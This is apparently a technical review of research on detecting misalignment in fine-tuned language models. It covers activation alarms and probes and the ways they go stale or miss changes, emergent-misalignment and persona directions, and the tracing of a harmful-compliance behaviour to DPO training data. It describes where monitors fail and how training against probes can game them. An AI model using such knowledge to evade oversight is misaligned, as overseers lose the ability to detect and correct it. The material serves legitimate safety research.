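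A change in another behaviour can sometimes give earlier warning than activations do. *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned traits throughout Model Training* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on flawed medical answers, its hallucination scores rose before its malicious behaviour did, by 18 to 22 checkpoints. But with flawed maths answers, hallucination rose without any later rise in malicious behaviour. Making things up is close to what flawed medical answers teach directly, so the early rise may reflect what the model was learning from its data rather than a move towards malice.

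The main advantage of the activation alarm is that it needs only one pass over 115 prompts at each checkpoint, with no generated text and no judge. Calibrating it, however, requires a judge to score 11,232 answers for each model (72 questions at each of 13 checkpoints, across four datasets with three seeds each). Testing all 13 checkpoints of a new run directly would require scoring 936 answers, so the alarm saves judging only after about a dozen runs on the same model. Nghiem and colleagues recommend running it throughout training and doing a full behavioural test when it goes off.

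### Outside the calibrated setting

The alarm is much less reliable when the model, training method or starting point differs from those in its calibration data. All results in this table use seven traits and a random forest. The last two results come from the earlier version of the paper and use a danger line of 5%.

| Setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
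| Qwen 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, calibrated on LoRA runs | 14.8% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B, already misaligned at the start | 44% | 0% |

The alarm failed completely on Qwen 14B partly because of its threshold, but even the best threshold chosen with hindsight missed 38.2% of the dangerous checkpoints while keeping false positives below 10%. A linear regressor transferred better and missed 34.5% at the original threshold. Phi-4's success shows that an alarm sometimes works on a larger model, but a user could not tell from an unlabelled run whether it had. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased the extraction prompts, the main alarm ranked checkpoints almost as well as before (an AUROC of 0.984), but it missed 8.8% of the dangerous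 ones instead of 1.8%.

Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, whereas LoRA trains only a small correction to them. The shifts pointed in much the same direction under both methods, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 in every combination of model and dataset. However, they built up over about 60 steps under LoRA and reached full size within the first ten under full fine-tuning. An alarm that had learned to infer the degree of misalignment from distance was therefore badly calibrated. One that used only the distance along the shared axis had a miss rate of 30.6% to 48.7%, depending on the regressor.

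Most of the full alarm's errors under full fine-tuning came from the number sequences, where it missed 51.2% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 7.6% and 3.2% on the two bad-advice datasets. Some of the number-sequence misses may not be real, because Mistral's answers on that dataset had become mostly incoherent, and the team attributes its high misalignment scores to this.

For the last row, the team began with a Mistral model that already gave about 7% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, then fine-tuned it further. The 44% is very imprecise because it comes from nine runs, and its 95% interval runs from 11% to 81%. The team tried recalibrating the alarm on the misaligned model, but the new version flagged every safe checkpoint because the model had started above the danger line. The alarm measures change from a starting point, so someone has to check by other means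 that the starting model is sound.

Like any projection shift, the alarm also depends on the original directions keeping their meaning. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, offers some support for this assumption. They mapped personality traits in the activations of aligned models and of versions corrupted by fine-tuning, and found the geometry highly stable between the two. But fine-tuning could still have rotated all the directions together. The angles between them would then be unchanged, but a projection onto the old honesty direction would no longer measure the same thing.

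## When fine-tuning moves what the probe reads

If a fine-tuned model scores higher than the original on a recklessness probe, it may be more reckless, or the old direction may no longer measure recklessness. To tell these apart, researchers can run the labelled answers used to build the probe through the fine-tuned model. The labels still apply, because an answer that recommends using a frayed cord is reckless whichever model processes it. If the probe no longer separates these answers, the representation has changed, regardless of how reckless the model's own answers are.

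Researchers can use three kinds of probe for this check. A frozen probe keeps the weights fitted on the original model. A refitted probe has new weights, trained on the fine-tuned model's own activations. A realigned probe keeps the old weights but first converts the new activations into the old coordinates. To find the conversion, researchers run the same texts through both models and choose the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ that come closest to

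$$A h'_i + c \approx h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the original model's activation for text $i$ and $h'_i$ is the fine-tuned model's. This requires no labels. The result is still a linear probe, because

$$w \cdot (A h' + c) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h' + (w \cdot c + b)$$

For example, imagine activations with two entries. Reckless answers average (1, 0), careful answers average (−1, 0), and both entries vary with a standard deviation of 1. The probe scores the first entry and flags anything above zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 and flags 16% of the careful answers. Fine-tuning could change this in four ways:

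| What fine-tuning does | Frozen probe | Realigned probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to the first entry of every activation | AUROC 0.92, but flags 84% of careful answers | 0.92, and the old threshold works | 0.92, with a new threshold |
| Rotates all activations by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Removes the difference between the averages | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Changes only how later layers use the activations | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

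If all three probes fail, the information is probably gone from that layer, although it could survive at another layer or in a form that no linear probe can detect. The model's behaviour may have changed even if all three succeed, and only a behavioural test would reveal this. Real fine-tuning can combine several of these changes.

Realignment can hide the projection shift being measured. A least-squares fit with a constant term makes the converted activations match the original ones on average, so a realigned probe always gives an average shift of zero on the texts used for fitting. Fitting the map on unrelated texts helps, but it still removes any change common to all texts. Activations alone aren't enough to tell whether such a change is a new disposition or just a new offset.

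### How often frozen probes fail

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often frozen probes become stale, meaning they lose accuracy because the model has changed. The probes used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect four properties of prompts, such as whether a prompt contains someone's phone number. Fine-tuning can't change these properties, so any loss of accuracy must come from a change in the model's representations.

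Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision. After these updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of 840 tests, and no probe fell below 0.70. Other updates used LoRA to train the models on general instructions, safety behaviour or the removal of personal information. These caused drops of at least 0.05 in about 43% of tests, and 13.75% of the probes ended below 0.70. When Duan applied LoRA to a model that was already quantized, the share of tests with drops this large rose to 54%. The tests overlap heavily, since the five probes in each group shared most of their training data and many updates were the same adapter stored in two ways.

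The failure rate depended strongly on the property. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization:

| Property of the prompt | Original AUROC (median) | Drops of at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe, not just alarming | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

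The probes that failed most often were also the weakest to begin with, partly because of how AUROC works. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, losing a quarter of the separation between them lowers an AUROC of 0.848 by 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.993 by only 0.026, so only the weaker probe's loss would count as a large drop. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the median losses still differ when converted to separation, at roughly 31% for personal information and 8% for unsafe prompts. One of the three LoRA adapters also taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the features that the personal-information probe used.

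As with new datasets, the drop in performance was more serious at a strict threshold. For high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases detected at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. In 42 tests, refitted probes regained a median of 98.1% of it. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and realignment without labels repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the loss, but the typical probe recovered much more. Realigned probes for personal information scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching activations from the same text. The evidence therefore points more to rotation and similar changes of coordinates than to lost information.

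Probes for behavioural framings may be more fragile than these figures suggest, because they usually take activations from responses. Across 12 comparisons, Duan found an average drop of 0.082 for probes on responses and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much faster decay during continued training, with frozen probes falling to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant, as in the formula above) restored performance in all nine cases tested. A pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions. Dingeto's models were small, with at most 160 million parameters, so the speed of decay may not carry over to chatbots.

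The same paper includes a case in which information really was lost. Dingeto trained a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions from short written explanations of them. Anything the explanations left out tended to disappear from the activations. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too, so no realignment could have helped. The model's ability to predict text was unchanged, so an ordinary check on training would not have detected the problem.

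### Why other probes survive

More fine-tuning sometimes does less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones containing similar alarming words. The probes then scored the same prompts in "distilled" versions of the models, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model.

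| Base model | Rotation after distillation | Original AUROC | Frozen probe after distillation | Refitted probe after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

In instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the direction separating the two classes rotated by 17° to 34°, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. Comparison with the original model slightly understates the loss from freezing the probes, because the classes were easier to separate after training. Across the eight models, the frozen probes' AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of refitted probes.

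A frozen direction keeps a fraction of the separation roughly equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, which is 0.82 for 35°. In the two-entry example above, a 35° rotation would lower the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88. Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that refitted probes achieved on the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. A likely reason is that the angle measures how far the difference in means rotated, while a logistic probe's weights point in a somewhat different direction. Movement perpendicular to those weights doesn't affect the score. This explanation is tentative because there were only four distilled models.

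The thresholds were less stable. On a second dataset, the original probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same thresholds flagged 38% to 68% of them, although the AUROC on that dataset changed by at most 0.042. This resembles the first row of the table of possible changes, where the probe still ranks prompts correctly but needs a new threshold.

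Tsatsos and Duan agree on the property they both tested, whether a prompt is unsafe. Duan's probe for this property was the most stable in that study, and it used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's. The choice of property therefore probably accounts for much of the difference in their overall results. The choice of tokens may also matter, since Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted one. *Represented but misread* cites evidence that much of what chat training adds is concentrated in the formatting tokens between turns. Duan also tested six fixed layers, including poor ones, whereas Tsatsos chose a good layer for each model.

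How much the activations change also depends on the kind of training. Tsatsos had planned to include models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', so they offered almost no test of whether a probe still works after training.

The same training data can affect two models differently. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that contained invented companies and people. A frozen probe's AUROC for separating real entities from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3 14B, but only to 0.82 in Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen's AUROC fell only to 0.75 when the team trained the update on the pretrained model and then added it to the chat model.

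AUROC may also have missed a change in Llama, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. On a related measure that left out well-known fictional characters, the gap between the probabilities that linear probes gave to real and made-up entities shrank from 28.6 percentage points to 11.1.

The probe was meant to detect what the model believes, and the training was meant to change those beliefs, so stored texts can't show how much of the fall in AUROC is probe error. When asked directly, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before fine-tuning. Some of the fall may therefore be a correct measurement of a confused model. The same problem arises for a probe that uses the last prompt token to predict how the model will answer.

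### Fine-tuned characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared frozen and refitted probes on models fine-tuned to play characters from the past. They used 15 characters, including Darwin, and two training methods, which gave 30 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One method was supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. The other, open character training, started from a written description of the character and trained the model first to prefer in-character answers over its usual ones, then to describe itself as that character.

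The probe separated true statements from false ones. To compare scores between models, the team rescaled each probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

$$s_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{s - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

The refitted probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original direction after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.40 after character training. (Another analysis in the paper gives about 0.97 for supervised fine-tuning.)

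After character training, both frozen and refitted probes showed that falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an ether, had moved closer to the true statements. On the refitted probes, these falsehoods rose by 0.201 relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected. Only the refitted probes showed that modern truths rejected in the character's era had moved the other way, falling by 0.146 relative to truths accepted in that era. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which supports the refitted probes' result and indicates that the frozen probes missed a real change.

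Rotation doesn't always hide a change in this way. In models with emergent misalignment, the cosine similarity was about 0.58, but frozen probes showed shifts at least as large as refitted probes did. In these models, false statements, including some about historical atrocities, had moved towards the true end of the scale.

The largest rotations come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and found that the first usable ones appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70°. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model's activations still made its answers more evil, sycophantic or impolite.

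These results are compatible because a direction can be accurate enough for steering but too noisy for detection. Adding a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction still moves activations substantially along that direction. A random vector with about 4,000 entries would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. The vector's other components may have little effect on behaviour, but in detection they add noise to every score. In the two-entry example, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 would have an AUROC of only 0.66. The study shows that early directions remain useful for steering, but not that an early probe would still be a good detector.

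### Information that the model begins to use

Fine-tuning can change how a model treats users without making it represent anything new. For example, the model might still represent a frayed cord as dangerous but stop warning people about it. A probe for danger would then score the same before and after training, whether it was kept frozen or refitted to the fine-tuned model.

Two studies suggest that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, often changes how a model uses information more than whether the information is there. *Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B on 100 moral dilemmas from *Game of Thrones* and *Attack on Titan*. It presented each dilemma in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract way, so "framing" here refers to the prompt.

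| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Change in preference for "Yes" over "No" | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between the framing and judgement directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The change in preference is measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The judgement direction raises "Yes" relative to "No" in the model's output. Both versions represented the framing, but only the instruction-tuned one changed its verdict. An intervention confirmed that the effect depended on specific components. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average reduced the change in preference from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect.

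The pretrained model's result is harder to interpret. Judging from the confidence intervals, its response to the framing varied by only about 0.6 logits from one dilemma to the next, compared with nearly 14 for the tuned model. It may not have treated the prompt as a yes-or-no question, in which case almost no information would have affected its answer. Probe accuracy was also at least 0.85 at every layer, including the earliest, so the probe may have identified the framing from the prompts' wording alone. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* offers partial support from 13 other models. It found a representation of moral endorsement in the pretrained versions, but supervised fine-tuning also reshaped that representation.

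*Represented but misread* reports changes in both directions. In it, Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average, by 0.34 standard deviations of separation. For a model that starts at chance, this would lower the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41.

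Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether these statements were true, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed their answers.

Laubrock located the change by copying activations from one version of a model into another. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the activations at the tokens after the text, not in those of the text itself, so a probe that averages over the text could miss it completely. In earlier layers, changes in the representation of the negated statements also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested.

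Training data can determine what a model does with the information. In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of who had written news texts. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it ranked chat messages backwards. A probe trained on news texts in the base model made the same mistake. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to use a direction that works for news but points the wrong way for chats. A probe on the base model may therefore help predict how a behaviour will generalise, including where it will go wrong.

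### When a probe becomes part of training

Some researchers use probe scores to train a model. The score then stops being an independent measure of behaviour, because training can improve the score without improving the behaviour. Choosing between finished models by their probe scores creates a weaker version of the same problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) therefore evaluates behaviour separately and fits fresh probes after training. A fresh probe shows whether the property is still decodable, but judging the behaviour requires tests that played no part in training.

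### Recalibrating a probe

After fine-tuning, a team with a recklessness probe could check and repair it as follows:

1. Run the stored test answers through the fine-tuned model. Record the frozen probe's AUROC and its error rates at the old threshold.
2. If the AUROC has fallen, refit the probe on the stored training answers, using the new activations. Compare the two probes on the stored test answers.
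3. If the training answers are no longer available, fit a realignment map on unlabelled texts instead. Check it on texts left out of the fit.
4. If every probe fails, try other layers before concluding that the information is lost.
5. Collect new responses from the fine-tuned model, have people label them, and use them to test the probe and reset its threshold.
6. Compare the result with the model's behaviour, since a sound probe can't detect a change in how the model uses what it represents.

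The first four steps require no new labels. The stored answers keep their labels because their text hasn't changed, so refitting only requires processing them again. Realignment is mainly useful when the labelled answers are private or lost. Its map has about 16.8 million numbers to fit when activations have 4,096 entries. With fewer texts than entries, the map can match the fitting texts perfectly and still fail on others, so it needs a penalty or a simpler form. Dingeto found that the correction beyond rotation involved only 16 to 64 directions, which suggests that a simpler form could be enough.

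A team with dozens of probes could first recheck those most likely to fail. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes using features available before an update, such as the probe's original accuracy and layer. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler methods did. But the study covered only two models, and the predictor did little better than simple averages on a model absent from its training data.

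Nearly all the labelling work goes into the new responses. A false positive rate of 1% measured on 500 careful answers has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Estimating the AUROC to within about 0.03 takes roughly 100 careful and 100 reckless answers. If only 5% of the fine-tuned model's answers are reckless, the team would have to label about 2,000 random answers to find 100 reckless ones. Labelling more of the high-scoring answers would reduce that number, but the team would need to correct for the uneven sampling and still label some low-scoring answers to find the reckless ones the probe misses.

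A probe on the last prompt token takes more work to recalibrate if it predicts the model's own behaviour, because the old labels describe how the original model answered. Nghiem and colleagues' alarm is such a probe, and it failed on some models it had not been calibrated for. With 200 prompts and ten answers to each, the team would have to judge 2,000 answers after every update.

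## Finding changes no probe was built for and the data behind them

A team that monitors a fine-tuned model for recklessness, hostility and profanity may not notice that it has begun to recommend speculative shares. Each probe covers only one direction. Let $\Delta$ be the whole shift in the average activation, and suppose the probes' directions $d_1, \dots, d_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. They then cover this share of the shift's squared length:

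$$\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot \Delta)^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the shift has length 10 and three probes record 1, 0.5 and −1, they cover 2.25% of its squared length. The rest may be harmless, or it may include a change of stance that nobody thought to label. To find such a change, researchers have to start from the fine-tuned model and then work out how to label the difference.

### Average differences on unrelated text

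The simplest approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, took the difference at the middle layer, and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so the average shows a shift that is present whatever the subject. (A realigned probe would remove exactly this kind of shift.)

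The team turned the difference into words with a technique called Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word, replaced the last token's activation with a multiple of the difference, and recorded which words the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to every token's activation while it answered 20 unrelated requests. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

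To measure how informative these results were, the team gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to infer the purpose of each model's training. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A grader given the correct answer scored each guess from 1 to 5, with 2 for the broad goal and higher scores for details.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
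|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These figures reflect how well the agent identified subject matter more than how well it identified framing. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, and only six had emergent misalignment. For those six, an agent could score a 2 by naming the topic, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. In three of the six, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour from the differences alone.

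Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values along the direction of the shift, leaving the rest unchanged. The loss on the training data rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that resetting other directions also did damage.

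This explanation also accounts for the effect of adding ordinary text to the training data. A permanent cake representation worsens predictions about other subjects, so training no longer favours it. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents about false facts weakened the signal considerably, and with 40,000 web texts the agents no longer averaged above 2. The false beliefs also weakened in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in the other two models.

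Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so the method works best on the narrow fine-tunes that researchers build for experiments. It may also miss a change that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, because the unrelated text it uses seldom does.

### Sparse autoencoders and persona features

An average difference is a single vector that can combine many changes. A sparse autoencoder can break it into parts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

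$$z = f(W h + b), \qquad h \approx c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $z_i$ is how active that component is, $c$ is a constant vector, and $f$ sets most of the $z_i$ to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few components active. Nobody supplies labels. Researchers name a component afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. (Many papers call the components features or latents.)

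Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million components on GPT-4o and used it to find the "toxic persona":

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and calculated how much each component's average activation changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 components that rose most.
3. They steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these components from misaligned models reduced the misalignment.
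4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten.

Some of the resulting names resemble behavioural framings that a team might not have listed in advance. Two sarcasm components were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice. A component for understatement, which responds to fiction that plays down serious events, was more active in those trained on subtly wrong advice. Playing down danger is half the definition of recklessness used for the heater answers, so "understatement" would be a reasonable candidate for a new probe.

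The recipe still depends on knowing what problem to look for, because the 44 questions and the steering test both measure misalignment. When the team repeated the first two steps on the fine-tuning data instead of the questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm components were again among the 100 that rose most. But someone would have had to recognise them in that list, and the steering step would still have needed a behaviour to score.

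Ranking components by how much they rose also misses those that training weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 components that fell most. Many of the strongest respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions. The one that fell most is most active on the token that opens the assistant's reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. Subtracting such components from the original model often did little, which suggests that losing the helpful persona is not enough to produce a malicious one.

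It's less clear that this component represents helpfulness. GPT-5 described answers with more of it as clear, neutral and practical, and answers with less of it as creative, abstract and whimsical, which partly describes their style. The component could be restoring good conduct by restoring ChatGPT's usual tone. Only a set of answers in which helpfulness and tone vary independently would show which of the two it represents.

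### The good-advice objection

A 2025 forum post, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly reproduces the OpenAI result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its author trained both models on bad medical advice, took the difference in average activations at the last prompt token, and compared it with the directions of 131,072 autoencoder components. From the 200 closest in each model, the author chose ten that looked relevant to misalignment, including an "evil persona" component in Llama and a sadism component in Qwen. Removing the ten from a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers, though not to zero.

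But many of the same components also rose in models trained on good medical advice, especially in Llama, though they rose more with bad advice. The size of the rise with good advice surprised the author. One tentative explanation in the post is that chat training strongly suppresses these components, and any further training weakens that suppression a little. If so, a list of sinister-sounding components that rose after fine-tuning is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

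The similarities were also small. The ten Llama components had cosines of 0.079 to 0.134 with the difference, so each accounts for at most 2% of the difference's squared length. If all these directions were random, the largest of the 131,072 cosines would be expected to be about 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because three Llama runs with different seeds shared 145 of their top 200 components, including all ten. However, this agreement doesn't rule out a side effect of medical fine-tuning in general, which would also recur in every run.

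*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* shows how large the general effect can be. It measures fine-tuned versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model along two nearly perpendicular directions, one from the base model to the chat model and the other from aligned to misaligned responses. Training on secure or insecure code moved the chat model back towards the base model by about the same amount, with a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80. Along the misalignment direction, LoRA training on insecure code gave a cosine of 0.11, and secure code gave roughly zero. By squared cosine, the general effect made up more than half of the shift and the misaligned part about 1%.

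As with projection shifts, researchers therefore need a control, and should rank components by the difference between a model trained on bad answers and one trained on good answers to the same prompts. OpenAI's search for weakened components included control models of this kind, which makes its main finding more convincing.

### A direction from the model's own misaligned answers

Once a fine-tuned model gives some bad answers, researchers can use them as labelled data. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* does this with a Qwen2.5 14B model that was trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. A judge sorted the answers into aligned and misaligned, and the difference between the two groups' mean activations gave a direction at each of the 48 layers. The same model wrote both groups without any special instruction, so neither authorship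 nor a system prompt can explain the difference. The method still needs a judge that can recognise the behaviour, so it suits a change that someone has noticed but not yet described well.

Adding the direction to the original chat model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. For the reverse test, the team extracted directions from a version with a much smaller LoRA adapter. Removing each layer's direction from that layer cut this version's misalignment from 11.25% to zero, and removing the layer 24 direction from every layer cut it to 1%.

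Removing the layer-24 direction also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a different model, which was fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Both models were fine-tuned from the same original and had learned to give bad advice, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the direction transfers.

The team also tried to extract narrower directions using only answers about gender, medicine or money. Steering with the gender direction made every misaligned answer sexist. But the narrow directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, so they may just combine general misalignment with a topic.

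Directions transfer less well between more distant models. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the directions from the base and chat versions of the 32-billion-parameter model had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. This fell to 0.31 when the activations were rescaled to vary equally in all directions, which suggests that much of the similarity came from a few high-variance directions. Transplanting a direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

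The training method also matters. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code moved the chat model slightly against the misalignment direction and produced almost no misaligned answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. So suppressing a direction during training isn't necessarily safe, even if removing it from a finished model reduces misalignment.

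### Tracing a change to training examples

After finding a change, a team will usually want to know which training examples caused it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tried to find these examples for OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They studied a training stage called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used 378,341 examples. Each example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

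After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the user added a harmless instruction about format. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor without such an instruction, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Across 120 such prompts from real users, it complied 7.63% of the time on average.

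The method represents both the behaviour and the training data as differences between activations. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activation over response $r$ to prompt $p$, as read by the model before DPO. For a prompt whose response changed from $r_0$ to $r_1$, and a training example with prompt $q$, accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$,

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0), \qquad v_{\text{example}} = \bar a(q, r^+) - \bar a(q, r^-)$$

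The researchers averaged the behaviour vector over 150 generated prompts that showed the problem, then ranked every training example by its vector's cosine similarity to that average. This method uses the rejected response where persona-vector screening uses the model's own answer. Both vectors come from the same model reading different texts, so they measure only the part of the shift that comes from the text.

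The top-ranked examples were mostly requests for offensive or explicit material, often with detailed instructions about tone or format, in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. To test whether such examples caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They compared their ranking with a toxicity score from a judge model and with a method that estimates each example's influence from the training gradient. The figures are the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

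| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap labels on 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 examples closest to the behaviour vector and retraining cut the harmful rate by 63%, which is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be. It is weaker evidence that ranking by activations is the best method, since removing a tenth as many examples chosen by the toxicity judge cut the rate by 54%. The published intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, and that variation could explain why the gradient method did worse after removing more data. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the selected examples cut the rate by 78%, but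 doing so on random examples cut it by 35%, so the choice of examples doesn't account for all of the reduction.

Removing whole sources produced the largest reduction. Twenty language models had written the responses, and the researchers dropped every example involving the four whose accepted responses appeared most often near the top of the ranking. This reduced the harmful rate to 1.17%, a cut that Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, reports as 84% and the paper rounds to 85%. The researchers selected these four models with a variant of the method that scores each example by its best match among the 150 vectors instead of by their average. Removing the four models selected with the averaged vector reduced the rate to 2.33%, a cut of 69%. The four models selected by best match wrote about 24% of all the accepted responses, and neither version of the study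 reports a control that removes four models at random.

One of the two researchers works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so this is a company's report on its own method. It covers one harmful behaviour in one model family. The report puts the cost of ranking the data at about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge, but leaves out the cost of building the vector. Finding the 150 prompts required generating about 3.2 million responses. If the judge scored all of them, it scored about four times as many as it needed to rank the training data directly.

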